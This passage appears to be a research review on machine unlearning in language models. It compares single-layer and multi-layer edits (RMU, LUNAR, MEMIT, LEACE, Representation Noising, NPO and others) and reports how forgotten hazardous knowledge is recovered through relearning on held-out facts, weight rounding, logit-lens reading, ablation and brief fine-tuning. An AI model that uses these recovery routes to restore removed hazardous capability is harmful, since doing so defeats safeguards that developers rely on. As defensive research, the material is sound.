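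Kim and colleagues also added per-input layers to other methods. RMU's forget quality rose from 0.088 to 0.394, again in a single run. I would not read much into this gain, because in another of their experiments, rounding RMU's weights to 8 bits, which doesn't involve choosing layers, raised its average forget quality from 0.14 to 0.50. The effect on utility is clearer. The utility score for a form of gradient ascent that also trains on the retain set rose from 0.797 to 0.944, about the same as the oracle's 0.943.

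On WMDP, TULIP lowered Zephyr's biology accuracy from 64.7% to 37.0%. RMU lowered it only to 45.2%, a much weaker result than the 31.2% Li and colleagues reported for RMU. The retain set may again explain the difference between the two RMU results, since Kim and colleagues used ordinary biology texts and Li and colleagues used Wikipedia articles.

TULIP's forget quality was 0.81 on reworded questions and 0.92 after 8-bit rounding, but fell from 0.89 to 0.30 after 4-bit rounding. The forget quality of LUNAR, which makes large changes to one matrix, fell only from 0.54 to 0.45. Kim and colleagues suspect that TULIP's change is too localised to survive such coarse rounding. The paper and its appendices include no relearning test. This is a serious gap, because an edit that 4-bit rounding can partly undo may not survive fine-tuning either.

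### Editing the layers that look a fact up

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) ran a relearning test in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They built on the previous section's account of recall, in which lookup comes before extraction. An edit that damages only extraction leaves the fact in the hidden state, and another kind of question may bring it out, so they edited the MLPs that perform the lookup.

To find these MLPs, they used facts about 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football, and trained linear probes to predict each athlete's sport from the hidden state after each layer. Accuracy rose quickly in layers 2 to 7 of Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, so they trained only the MLPs in those layers, using a loss on the model's final answer.

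For comparison, they ran the same training on components chosen by causal tracing and by attribution patching, a faster approximation of causal tracing. Each set had as many weights as the lookup MLPs. They also trained all the MLPs, and then the whole model. The table shows the results for models trained to forget every basketball player. The multiple-choice questions had four options, so guessing scores 25%.

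| Weights trained | Direct questions (%) | Multiple choice (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 59.5 |

After the attribution-patching edit, the models never gave the right sport when asked directly, but they picked it from a list 77% of the time. Causal tracing and attribution patching had mostly selected later MLPs, which help turn a known fact into an answer. In a related experiment that taught the models a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, probes on the early layers could still identify the original sport almost perfectly after edits of this kind, but did much worse after the lookup edit.

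To test relearning, Guo and colleagues retrained these models on the correct sports for half of the edited athletes, then tested them on the other half. Retraining brought back as much as 63% of the forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after the lookup edit. The retraining data didn't include the tested athletes, so the models couldn't have learned those answers from it.

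An appendix weakens this apparently strong support for careful placement. Training the whole model, all the MLPs or even a random selection of components gave results competitive with the lookup edit. On multiple-choice questions, the lookup edit and whole-model training both ended below the guessing rate. A well-chosen location therefore had no clear advantage over not choosing one, although a badly chosen location did make knowledge easier to recover.

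The relearning evidence is also limited to this one task. When the models had to forget a whole sport, retraining on half of its players completely restored the other half under every method, because a model can learn the general rule that these athletes play basketball. On CounterFact, the collection of assorted facts used by Hase and colleagues, retraining restored no more than 7% accuracy under any method. Guo and colleagues conclude that the relearning test on this dataset was too weak to distinguish the methods.

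Guo and colleagues present their results as a partial answer to Hase and colleagues, who had questioned whether locating a fact in a model helps with editing it. The two studies conflict less than this suggests. Both found causal tracing to be a poor guide, and Hase and colleagues measured only whether an edit took effect, while Guo and colleagues also measured whether it lasted. The lookup edit also changes the MLPs of six or seven layers, so it is not a single-layer edit.

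### Early layers or late ones?

Other studies favour later layers than Guo and colleagues do. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) varied the number and position of the updated layers in the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B. The original model scored 5.80 on two measures of forgetting, where lower is better. Updating one late layer lowered the scores to 2.35 and 2.50, and updating eight, mostly in the middle and later part of the network, lowered them to 1.30 and 1.32 with no loss of utility. Position also mattered, since choosing layers from the wrong region gave worse results.

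Part of the disagreement comes from confusing the layer where the loss is applied with the layers whose weights change. Guo and colleagues apply their loss at the end of the model but change only early weights, so a late loss and an early edit are compatible. This distinction doesn't explain why *Forgetting Only What Matters* recommends changing the later weights themselves. Late edits may score well because they block the answer just before the output. The experiments on athletes suggest that retraining undoes this kind of edit most easily.

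However, *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) found an advantage for later layers in a relearning test. Its method trains the model so that small disturbances to the hidden states at one chosen layer don't bring the forgotten text back. On a books benchmark, less knowledge returned under heavier relearning when that layer was in the middle or towards the end, such as layer 23 or 32. But privacy leakage, measured separately, got worse as relearning continued, whichever layer was used.

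Nobody has yet explained these differences. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), the reason unlearned models relearn so easily "remains poorly understood". Until someone explains this, developers can't predict the best layer and have to try several, testing each for relearning.

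## What happens when the intervention is repeated at several layers?

A developer who can't predict the best layer might edit several and hope that at least one edit resists recovery. One could test this by applying the same method at a single layer and again at several, then trying to recover the knowledge from both models in the same way. Nobody appears to have published that comparison for a language model. The study of Llama-3.2-1B in the previous section compared one updated layer with eight, but it measured forgetting, not recovery. Ren and colleagues classify methods by their goal and by the part of the model they act on, not by how many layers they edit. The layers in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) are successive rounds of unlearning on parts of the forget set, not layers of the model.

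LUNAR comes closest to providing direct evidence. It applies its method at one layer and at several, but reports recovery tests only for the multi-layer version. Other methods act at many layers by design, and their results show which recovery attempts this can and can't block.

### LUNAR at one layer and at several

Shen and colleagues call the multi-layer version Top-K. It ranks the layers by the score that LUNAR normally uses to choose one, then edits the best *K*. Training shifts each edited layer's MLP output by that layer's own unlearning vector. For Llama2-7B, *K* is 3.

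The extra layers cost almost no computation. Shen and colleagues estimate LUNAR's operations per token as

2*N* + 6*nE*,

where *N* is the number of weights in the model, *n* the number LUNAR trains and *E* the number of passes through the data. With LoRA at their typical settings, *n* is about 65,000 for one layer of Llama2-7B and *E* is 20. Training then takes about 8 million operations per token, on top of 14 billion for running the full model once. Three layers raise the 8 million to 24 million, which increases the total by about 0.1%.

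Forgetting hardly changed either. The table compares the two versions by Deviation Score, which combines forgetting and retention, with lower scores being better. The Top-K values are derived from the forget and retain scores that Shen and colleagues report.

| Deviation Score | Llama2-7B | Gemma-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PISTOL: one layer | 7.8 | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| PISTOL: Top-K | 8.0 | 6.0 | 10.1 |
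| TOFU: one layer | 14.9 | 13.1 | 14.3 |
| TOFU: Top-K | 14.0 | 13.5 | 14.8 |

The only large difference is for Qwen2-7B on PISTOL, where the retain score fell from 0.943 to 0.900. Both versions forgot almost everything that the forget score can detect, so extra layers could barely improve it.

Editing more layers causes a larger loss of utility when utility is measured by mean reciprocal rank. Each token of the correct answer scores 1 divided by the rank the model gives it, so a token ranked first counts as 1 and a token ranked fourth as 1/4. On the TOFU authors that the model should remember, the mean score fell from 0.605 to 0.513 on Llama2-7B and from 0.954 to 0.820 on Gemma-7B when LUNAR edited more layers, but only from 0.952 to 0.942 on Qwen2-7B. The usual retain score does not reflect this loss, because the word overlap between the models' written answers and the correct ones changed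 by about 0.01 at most.

The damage doesn't appear on PISTOL, where the same measure stayed level on two models and rose on Gemma-7B. When Shen and colleagues removed a second contract after the first, Top-K kept slightly more of the retain set than the single-layer version on all three models. On Qwen2-7B, for example, its retain score was 0.806, compared with 0.777 for the single-layer version. The damage from intervening at three layers therefore seems tolerable, although the results don't show how it would grow at ten or twenty.

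The recovery results are harder to interpret because skipping the edited layers also damages the model, and Top-K edits more layers, so there are more to skip. With its edited layers skipped, for example, Gemma-7B answered "1999 to 1999" when asked how many years a warranty lasted.

The published table lacks a useful control, which is to skip the same three layers in the model as it was before unlearning. If that model also fails to answer questions about the contract, the skipping test can't show whether the edited model still holds the facts. The outside test in *Red teaming LLM unlearning* applied different attack methods to a single-layer edit, so it can't replace this control.

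### Sharing one change among several layers

LUNAR's Top-K version makes a separate, full-sized change at each layer. MEMIT, which Meng and colleagues introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), instead divides one change among several layers to insert thousands of facts at once. Hase and colleagues included MEMIT as one of the five-layer methods in their experiments.

For each fact, MEMIT first finds a hidden state *z* at the last edited layer, *L*, that makes the model give the new answer. It then works through the edited layers in order. At layer *l*, it measures how far the current hidden state *h*_L still is from *z* and gives that layer the share

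*r*_l = (*z* − *h*_L) / (*L* − *l* + 1).

The divisor is the number of edited layers left, including the current one. MEMIT then changes that layer's down-projection by

*Δ* = (*C* + *X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹ *X*ᵀ*R*.

The rows of *X* are the inputs to the down-projection, as in LUNAR's closed form, but here they come only from the facts being edited. The rows of *R* are the shares *r*_l for those facts. The matrix *C* summarises the inputs that ordinary text produces and penalises changes that would affect them.

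Suppose the target is 10 units away and there are five layers to edit. If each edit achieves its full share, it moves the hidden state by 2 units. Edits usually fall short of this because they must also protect ordinary text. The table shows what happens if each edit achieves only half its share.

| Edited layer | Distance left | Share | Movement delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10.00 | 10.00 / 5 = 2.00 | 1.00 |
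| Second | 9.00 | 9.00 / 4 = 2.25 | 1.13 |
| Third | 7.88 | 7.88 / 3 = 2.63 | 1.31 |
| Fourth | 6.56 | 6.56 / 2 = 3.28 | 1.64 |
| Fifth | 4.92 | 4.92 / 1 = 4.92 | 2.46 |

The hidden state ends 2.46 units from the target. With a fixed share of 2 units per layer, it would have ended 5 units away. MEMIT gets closer because it recalculates the distance after every edit, so later layers make up part of the earlier layers' shortfall.

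LUNAR's training target at each layer is the old output plus that layer's own vector, so the layers don't split a shared distance as they do in MEMIT. Suppose three layers each add a vector of length 10 in the same direction. The total shift is 30 units, ignoring how later layers respond to the altered hidden states. Undoing one edit leaves 20 units, twice the shift from a single edit. If MEMIT divides a 10-unit shift equally among five layers, undoing one change leaves 8 units, which may or may not be enough to hold the new answer.

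Stacking therefore provides backup protection that sharing does not, but it disturbs the model much more. This protection helps only against someone who undoes the edits one at a time. By the last edited layer, all the changes have been added to the same residual stream, so someone who can alter hidden states there could try to subtract the total.

Like ROME, MEMIT can produce the new answer without erasing the old fact from any layer.

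### Reading the answer from an earlier layer

The old answer may still be visible at the network's intermediate layers. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) used model editing to delete individual facts from models such as GPT-J, then looked for them by applying the logit lens at each intermediate layer. They collected the tokens that scored highest, or whose probability changed most from one layer to the next, and counted a fact as recovered if the right answer was among a limited number of these candidates.

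An attack that used the model's internals to produce 20 candidate answers recovered up to 38% of the facts that editing had supposedly deleted. Rewording the question, which requires no access to the internals, recovered up to 29%. A list of 20 candidates is much less useful than a single correct answer, but it may be enough when someone can check the candidates easily, as with a password.

Patil and colleagues then extended the deletion loss to intermediate layers. One defence penalises the model if the deleted answer ranks near the top of the logit lens at any of the chosen layers. Another trains the logit lens at those layers towards maximum entropy, so that no token stands out. If *p*ᵢ is the probability of token *i*, the entropy is

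−(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + … ).

With four possible tokens, probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give an entropy of 0.17. Equal probabilities of 25% give the maximum entropy, 1.39, and the logit lens then provides no information about which token is the answer.

The most effective defence lowered recovery from intermediate layers to 2.4%, down from 38%. But no single defence worked against every attack, and rewording remained difficult to defend against.

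This is good evidence that acting at several layers can block an attack that reads those layers. But the defences train the model against nearly the same measurement that the attack uses, so they may not stop other attacks. Łucki and colleagues found that RMU hid hazardous knowledge from the logit lens at every layer, yet directional ablation and brief fine-tuning still recovered it.

### Erasing a concept at every layer

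The logit lens is only one way of reading a hidden state. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) gives a guarantee that covers every linear reader, meaning any method that uses only weighted sums of the hidden state's entries, with fixed weights. Linear probes work this way, and so does the logit lens apart from its rescaling step.

LEACE takes examples that belong to different classes, such as words of different grammatical types. If the average hidden state is the same for every class, no linear reader can predict the class better than one that ignores the hidden state. LEACE makes these averages equal while changing the hidden states as little as possible. In symbols, it replaces *h* with

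*h* − *W*⁺*QW*(*h* − *μ*),

where *μ* is the average over all examples. The matrix *W* rescales the hidden states so that all directions vary equally and independently, *Q* keeps only the directions in which the class averages differ, and *W*⁺ reverses the rescaling. For a concept with *k* classes, LEACE removes at most *k* − 1 dimensions, so two classes cost only one dimension out of several thousand.

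Erasing a concept at one layer isn't enough, because a later layer may compute it again. Suppose the hidden states for French people are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those for Italians are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both averages are (0, 0), so LEACE has nothing to remove, and no linear classifier can separate the two nationalities.

An MLP with two neurons can separate the French examples from the Italian ones. One neuron outputs *h*₁ + *h*₂ when that sum is positive, and the other outputs −(*h*₁ + *h*₂) when it is negative. Their outputs sum to 2 for both French examples and 0 for both Italian ones. If the MLP writes this number into the residual stream, a linear reader at the next layer can identify the nationality perfectly.

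Belrose and colleagues' solution is concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer in order. Each eraser acts on hidden states that earlier erasers have changed, so it can remove whatever the latest layer has made linearly readable. In the example, it would remove the difference between 2 and 0 before the next layer could use it.

But the original pairs, such as (1, 1) and (1, −1), would pass through every eraser unchanged, so each MLP could compute the nationality again and a nonlinear probe could read it at any layer. More erasures would not change this, because the guarantee at each layer covers only linear readouts. Attention and MLPs are nonlinear, so the guarantee doesn't cover everything the model can do with its own hidden states.

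The guarantee also depends on the hidden states that Belrose and colleagues used to compute each eraser, and fine-tuning changes the model's hidden states. In the example, training could make an MLP write the 2 or 0 into a direction that the next eraser doesn't remove. Someone with the weights could also remove the erasers and run the original network, since scrubbing doesn't change how the network computes the concept.

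LEACE therefore works best when the reader is linear and the model stays fixed. It also needs class labels, so it is better suited to concepts like grammatical type or gender, which Belrose and colleagues studied, than to a whole body of knowledge in which every question has a different answer.

### Training hidden states away from their old values

A developer can also train the weights to change hidden states at several layers, instead of attaching erasers. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) did this with image models in *Reminiscence Attack on Residuals*, then trained the models further to test the result. Their work is one of the closer analogues to a relearning test on a multi-layer edit.

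A model that has unlearned a class of images should relearn it no faster than it would learn a class it has never seen. One test of this puts a class back into training and counts the steps until the model recognises it reliably. If the limit is 100 steps and the model needs 20, the score is 1 − 20/100 = 0.8. A high score suggests that the class was once in the training data. The test identified classes removed by standard unlearning methods with up to 90% accuracy, even when the models' outputs looked like those of retrained models.

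Xiao and colleagues traced the problem to layers far from the output, where images of the forgotten class still had closely related hidden states. Their remedy, Orthogonal Unlearning & Replay, begins with a loss summed over *k* chosen layers:

sum over forget-set images and chosen layers of (*h′*·*h*)²,

where *h* is the old hidden state and *h′* the new one. The loss is zero when the two are at right angles. An old state of (3, 4) could become (4, −3), since 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0. The square matters because a state that training has merely reversed, to (−3, −4), would give −25. Without the square, the loss would reward the reversal, although the reversed state contains the same information.

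Training a model so that its new hidden states are at right angles to the old ones doesn't guarantee that information is erased. Suppose training turns (3, 4) into (4, −3) and (1, 2) into (2, −1). Each new state is at right angles to the one it replaced, but the two new states are still easy to tell apart from each other. The later layers may be unable to use the rotated states, but further training could adapt them to do so.

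After the orthogonal phase, Xiao and colleagues train the model on the retain set to restore its utility. Even an attack adapted to the method then performed close to random guessing. By this test, the model no longer relearned the forgotten class noticeably differently from classes it had never seen. The method used 2–12% of the computation needed to retrain from scratch.

This result is encouraging for multi-layer edits, but the retain-set phase may account for some of the resistance, since Xiao and colleagues designed it to remove traces that the orthogonal phase leaves behind. Recognising one of a small number of image classes is also much simpler than recalling facts, which many kinds of question can elicit from a language model.

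### Adding noise at every layer

Representation Noising applies a similar idea to language models. Rosati and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, wanted to release a model's weights without letting others fine-tune it to produce harmful answers. Their aim was to resist harmful training in general, which is broader than forgetting a list of facts. The loss has the form

*L* = *S* + *α*·*N* − *β*·*A*.

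*S* is the ordinary training loss on harmless text, which preserves utility. *N* measures how far the hidden states for harmful text are from random noise, and *A* is the model's loss on harmful answers. Because *A* has a minus sign, training makes those answers less likely. The weights *α* and *β* set the balance among the three terms.

RMU and Representation Noising both use random targets. RMU pushes the hidden states for all hazardous text towards one fixed vector at one layer, while Representation Noising makes them resemble random noise throughout the network. No single vector accounts for that change, so there is no obvious direction to remove with the kind of ablation that undid RMU.

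Rosati and colleagues attribute the defence's success to its depth, meaning that it removes information about harmful text at all layers and not just near the output. To test this, they froze groups of layers while applying the defence, then tried to train the harmful behaviour back in. Freezing layers could make the defence much weaker. This supports their explanation, but freezing also leaves the defence fewer weights to change and prevents it from using whatever those particular layers do. The experiment is therefore a weaker test of depth than applying the same amount of change to one layer and to many.

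The defence also had limits in the original experiments, where higher learning rates and more harmful data could overcome it. Later in 2024, Qi and colleagues found in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that repeating the fine-tuning with different random seeds or slightly different settings could defeat the defence, even where it had held in the original evaluation.

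A random seed determines things like the order of the training examples. If a different order is enough to bring the behaviour back, the original result mostly shows that one particular training run failed to recover it. Representation Noising is the clearest case of a language-model defence that deliberately acts at every layer, but this did not make it durable. Acting at every layer may still have helped, since an equally strong defence at a single layer might have failed sooner.

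### Changing other directions at the same layers

Such failures may occur because an edit can reach every layer and still change mainly the parts of the hidden states that training restores easily. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* investigated this by recording MLP activations across all layers of Llama-3.1-8B before unlearning, after unlearning and after relearning.

The analysis splits the activations into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, and many minor ones account for the rest. For each component, the recovery ratio is the share of the unlearning change that relearning reverses. If a value was 10 at first, 2 after unlearning and 9 after relearning, the ratio is

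(2 − 9) / (2 − 10) = 0.875.

With several unlearning losses, most of the change occurred along the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of it. The minor components changed less, but relearning reversed a smaller share of that change.

A simplified model of training gives a reason. If *σ*² is the variance along a component, *T* the number of relearning steps and *c* a constant, then

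recovery ratio ≈ 1 − exp(−*cσ*²*T*).

When *cT* is 0.03, a component with a variance of 100 recovers by 95%, while one with a variance of 1 recovers by 3%. Texts on the same subject share the dominant components, so almost any example from that subject helps restore them. Minor components reflect what is specific to each text, so training on one text does little to restore the minor components of others.

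Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) uses this finding by removing the dominant components from the hidden states before computing the unlearning loss, so that training targets the minor ones. The experiments combine MCU with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which trains MLP outputs to be at right angles to their old values. Some runs also include CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant components from the weight updates.

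The relearning test consists of unlearning the whole forget set, fine-tuning on 80% of it and measuring accuracy on the other 20%. In the table, cells with an arrow show percentage accuracy after unlearning, then after relearning. The MMLU scores come from the cybersecurity runs.

| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 64.0 | 65.1 |
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 52.8 |
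| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 61.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 65.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 64.7 |

On cybersecurity, relearning almost fully reversed RMU and plain MLP Breaking. With CIR and MCU, accuracy after relearning stayed within seven points of random guessing, and MMLU hardly fell. CIR accounts for most of this improvement. Adding MCU to CIR lowered the cybersecurity score after relearning from 37.2 to 31.6. It also shrank the gap between the scores before and after relearning from 17.0 points to 5.7, but half of that reduction came from a higher score before relearning. MCU did little without CIR, lowering RMU's cybersecurity score after relearning only from 54.6 to 53.9.

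The experiment most relevant to the question of layers changed only which components MCU removed. All the runs were on cybersecurity, used MLP Breaking with CIR and removed 32 directions. After relearning, the score was 31.6% when the dominant components were removed, 36.9% with lower-ranked components and 37.6% with random directions. MMLU scores differed by no more than about half a point.

The direction of an edit can therefore affect recovery even when the number of edited layers stays the same. Adding layers may also change which directions the edit uses, so a fair comparison of one layer with several would have to control for both the number of layers and the directions. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* did not vary the number of layers. Its main evaluation concerns fine-tuning, and it leaves jailbreaks and rounding of the weights for future work.

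## Do weight changes spread over the whole network resist recovery?

Many unlearning methods compute their loss from the model's final answer and let training change weights throughout the network, as ordinary fine-tuning does. In most tests, these methods resist recovery only slightly better than RMU, which changes only three layers, and in some they do worse. This suggests that spreading an edit across the network is not enough to prevent recovery.

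### Gradient ascent and NPO

Gradient ascent and NPO (negative preference optimisation) are the best-known methods of this kind. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives to a piece of text in the forget set. Ordinary training raises *p* by minimising −log *p*. Gradient ascent drops the minus sign and minimises

log *p*.

This loss has no lower limit. Lowering *p* from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces it by 2.3, and so does lowering *p* from 0.0001 to 0.00001, even though the model has already stopped producing the text by then. Training can therefore keep changing the weights until the model is useless. Developers often add a second term to preserve performance on the retain set. If that term is the ordinary training loss on the retain set, the method is called gradient difference.

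NPO compares *p* with *p*₀, the probability that a frozen copy of the original model gives to the same text. Its loss is

(2/*β*) · log(1 + (*p*/*p*₀)^*β*),

where *β* is a positive number that controls how soon the pressure eases. For each text, NPO changes the weights in the same direction as gradient ascent, but multiplies the change by

2(*p*/*p*₀)^*β* / (1 + (*p*/*p*₀)^*β*).

At the start, *p* equals *p*₀ and the factor is 1, so the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. With *β* = 1, the factor falls to 0.2 when *p* reaches *p*₀/9, and to 0.02 when *p* reaches *p*₀/99. NPO therefore makes almost no further updates on texts that the model no longer produces, which makes it more stable than gradient ascent.

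Neither formula refers to a layer. Tian and Zhou, in *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation*, describe methods of this type as changing all of a model's parameters. A developer could, however, restrict the changes to a few layers or to the small matrices that LoRA adds.

### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, the 2024 paper that restored most of RMU's lost accuracy, used a relearning test designed to avoid teaching the model the answers. Deeb and Roger split the facts the model had been trained to forget into two groups, chosen so that learning the first wouldn't help it guess the second. They fine-tuned the unlearned model on the first group and tested it on the second. If the model then answered correctly, it must still have had the information, because the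 fine-tuning data didn't contain it.

The design depends on the two groups being independent. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* describes how this was arranged for several datasets. One contains questions about the years of major events. Another is MMLU, the general knowledge exam, divided so that the two groups never share a subject. A third is WMDP, without the questions that test a skill or repeat a fact found elsewhere in the set.

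Fine-tuning recovered 88% of the accuracy that the models had before unlearning, but that figure includes lucky guesses. If a model originally scored 65% on four-option questions, it would score about 57% after fine-tuning. Guessing alone gives 25%, so the model would have recovered 32 of its original 40 points above chance, or about 80%. This is still most of the knowledge, and Deeb and Roger conclude that none of the techniques they tested removed a significant fraction of the information from the weights.

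In *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of test on more methods, so we can roughly compare wide and narrow edits. Their version of gradient difference trains every weight, while RMU changes a few layers. RIA, a method from Deeb and Roger, trains the model to give the wrong options as answers. Random Birthdays is a set of invented people and their birth years. The table shows accuracy on Llama-3-8B after unlearning, then after retraining on the other group of facts.

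| Accuracy (%) | WMDP | Years | MMLU | Random Birthdays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.6 | 63.2 | 54.7 | 99.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 29.2 → 66.8 | 25.9 → 50.6 | 24.2 → 59.2 | 23.5 → 87.2 |
| Gradient difference | 30.5 → 62.4 | 25.9 → 68.3 | 35.0 → 57.6 | 64.9 → 80.2 |
| NPO | 35.6 → 58.4 | 26.5 → 67.7 | 31.2 → 38.8 | 71.3 → 78.3 |
| RIA | 26.2 → 52.2 | 18.3 → 65.8 | 26.7 → 48.4 | 61.7 → 73.8 |
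| RMU | 29.9 → 64.9 | 24.2 → 68.3 | 24.8 → 49.0 | 36.3 → 88.5 |

Averaged over the four datasets, accuracy after retraining is 67.1% for gradient difference and 67.7% for RMU. The two methods differ in their losses as well as in how many layers they change, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing more layers. But if changing every weight gave much protection, the gap should have been bigger than 0.6 points.

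NPO's 38.8% on MMLU is not a clear exception, because the NPO model from that run had lost far more than the forget set. It scored zero on separate tests of reasoning and factual knowledge. Some scores in the table, such as 68.3% on Years, are higher than the original model's, perhaps because retraining also made the models better at this type of question.

### Is one layer's share of the weights too small?

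Tian and Zhou (AAAI 2026) make the most direct case against RMU's narrow edit. They write that parameters from one layer are "insufficient to cover vulnerable areas across multiple layers", and that this leaves the model open to fine-tuning. They cite another paper for the claim, and their own results give it little support.

They unlearned Zephyr-7B's biology knowledge with several methods, then fine-tuned each model on a small number of texts. Some runs used texts from the forget set, and others used Wikipedia articles. The accuracies below are derived from their scores. The original model had an accuracy of 64.6%.

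| WMDP biology accuracy (%) | RMU | NPO | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| After unlearning | 29.1 | 30.0 | 27.9 |
| 5 forget-set texts | 40.8 | 47.5 | 53.5 |
| 10 forget-set texts | 48.4 | 53.0 | 60.8 |
| 50 forget-set texts | 63.9 | 64.0 | 63.6 |
| 10 Wikipedia texts | 29.9 | 41.8 | not reported |
| 500 Wikipedia texts | 31.5 | 60.2 | not reported |

With 5 or 10 forget-set texts, less knowledge returned under RMU than under either of the methods that change weights across the whole network. With 50, all three methods lost nearly all of their forgetting. On Wikipedia text, RMU's forgetting barely changed, while NPO lost most of its forgetting.

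This contrasts with the experiments of Łucki and colleagues, where ten harmless examples were enough to undo RMU. Tian and Zhou attribute the difference to the format of the retraining data. They used raw text, while Łucki and colleagues used material that a language model had turned into multiple-choice questions. If Tian and Zhou are right, the data format can change how wide and narrow methods rank, so a single relearning test can't show which kind resists recovery better.

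One of their experiments varied how many layers an intervention covered. Their method adds trained disturbances to the outputs of attention heads, to make the unlearning hold up better under fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 50 forget-set texts, accuracy was 58.9% with disturbances at all layers, 60.8% with the middle layers only, 62.2% with the early ones and 63.6% with the late ones. Using all layers thus reduced recovery by about two to five points. It also made the initial unlearning weaker, with accuracy before fine-tuning at 35.5%, compared with 31.8% for the middle layers. Disturbing a selected set of heads gave slightly better results than disturbing all layers, both before and after fine-tuning.

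### Wide edits that can't be reversed

Weight changes spread over the whole network can resist retraining if they are large enough, but so far changes that large have ruined the model. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested six methods on Yi-6B and Qwen-2.5-7B, including gradient ascent, NPO and training on random labels. They call forgetting reversible if brief retraining brings performance back near its original level, and irreversible if performance stays near its unlearned level. They count irreversible forgetting as targeted only if the damage is confined to the forget set.

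They first unlearned a single batch of material from Yi-6B, using scientific abstracts and computer code. At the highest of three learning rates, accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to between 60.3% and 75.6%, depending on the method. Retraining brought it back to at least 76.9% in every case. This is weaker evidence than Deeb and Roger's, because the retraining used the forget set itself.

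The more informative experiment processed 100 deletion requests in a row. The table gives Yi-6B's accuracy under gradient ascent after unlearning, then after retraining.

| Learning rate | Forget set (%) | Retain set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.9 | 65.5 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 16.8 → 80.8 | 14.4 → 65.2 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.1 → 80.0 | 6.2 → 65.0 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0 → 2.1 | 0.0 → 1.8 |

At the two lower learning rates, the model seemed to have lost almost everything, but retraining restored all of it. At the highest rate, retraining recovered almost nothing, but the model had lost the retain set too. NPO fell between these extremes at that rate, with retraining raising forget-set accuracy from 37.8% to 57.0% and retain-set accuracy only from 37.9% to 45.6%. No run on Yi-6B did lasting damage to the forget set while leaving the retain set intact.

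The number of unlearning requests can matter as much as the learning rate. When gradient ascent was used to make Qwen-2.5-7B unlearn mathematical reasoning problems, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ lowered its accuracy on a school maths test from 80.1% to zero. Retraining after six requests raised accuracy to 77.8%, but retraining after 100 left it at zero.

Xu and colleagues attribute the difference between recovery and irreversible collapse to how many layers are damaged. They compared each layer's hidden states before and after unlearning, for example by measuring how closely the main directions of variation still matched. Where the model recovered, its hidden states had largely kept their structure. A small weight change near the output can make the model choose the wrong tokens without disturbing that structure, so retraining has little to repair. Where the collapse was irreversible, damage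 had accumulated over many layers.

This somewhat supports the idea that an edit must reach many layers to last. But a higher learning rate makes changes larger as well as deeper, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. It also shows that measures of forgetting can be badly misleading in both directions. The score on one privacy test, used to estimate from a model's predictions whether it was trained on a text, returned to its original level after retraining, even in the model whose accuracy stayed at 2.1%.

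### An audit of 23 unlearned models

If wide edits leave the middle of the network mostly intact, the knowledge should still be visible there. Shone and Dunlap looked for it in their Anthropic fellowship project. They audited models that other people had unlearned and released, and found that most methods hide hazardous knowledge. Anthropic published the audit in November 2026, and Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) describes it. The audit covers 23 public checkpoints (saved versions of a model) and uses the 1,987 questions in WMDP's cybersecurity section.

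The unlearning appeared to have worked. The models' accuracy on the standard test had fallen towards chance, while their general performance had held up. Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of each possible answer. In 14 of the 23 checkpoints, the right answer still ranked first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

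A model with no relevant knowledge would rank the right answer first about a quarter of the time, or somewhat more often if the wording gives it away. Ranking it first most of the time is well above that rate. The other nine checkpoints may not have forgotten the material, since a badly damaged model would also fail this measure. The audit didn't examine whether any of the 14 could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

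Shone and Dunlap found two mechanisms behind the low scores. In the first, unlearning works like a backdoor, a hidden response that a particular input sets off. Certain neurons respond 20 to 100 times more strongly to cybersecurity text than they did before unlearning, but still respond weakly to other text. Their output adds noise that disrupts the calculation of the answer but leaves the knowledge in place. The methods with the best scores on the standard test work this way. RMU fits this description because its long random vector appears when the model reads a hazardous keyword.

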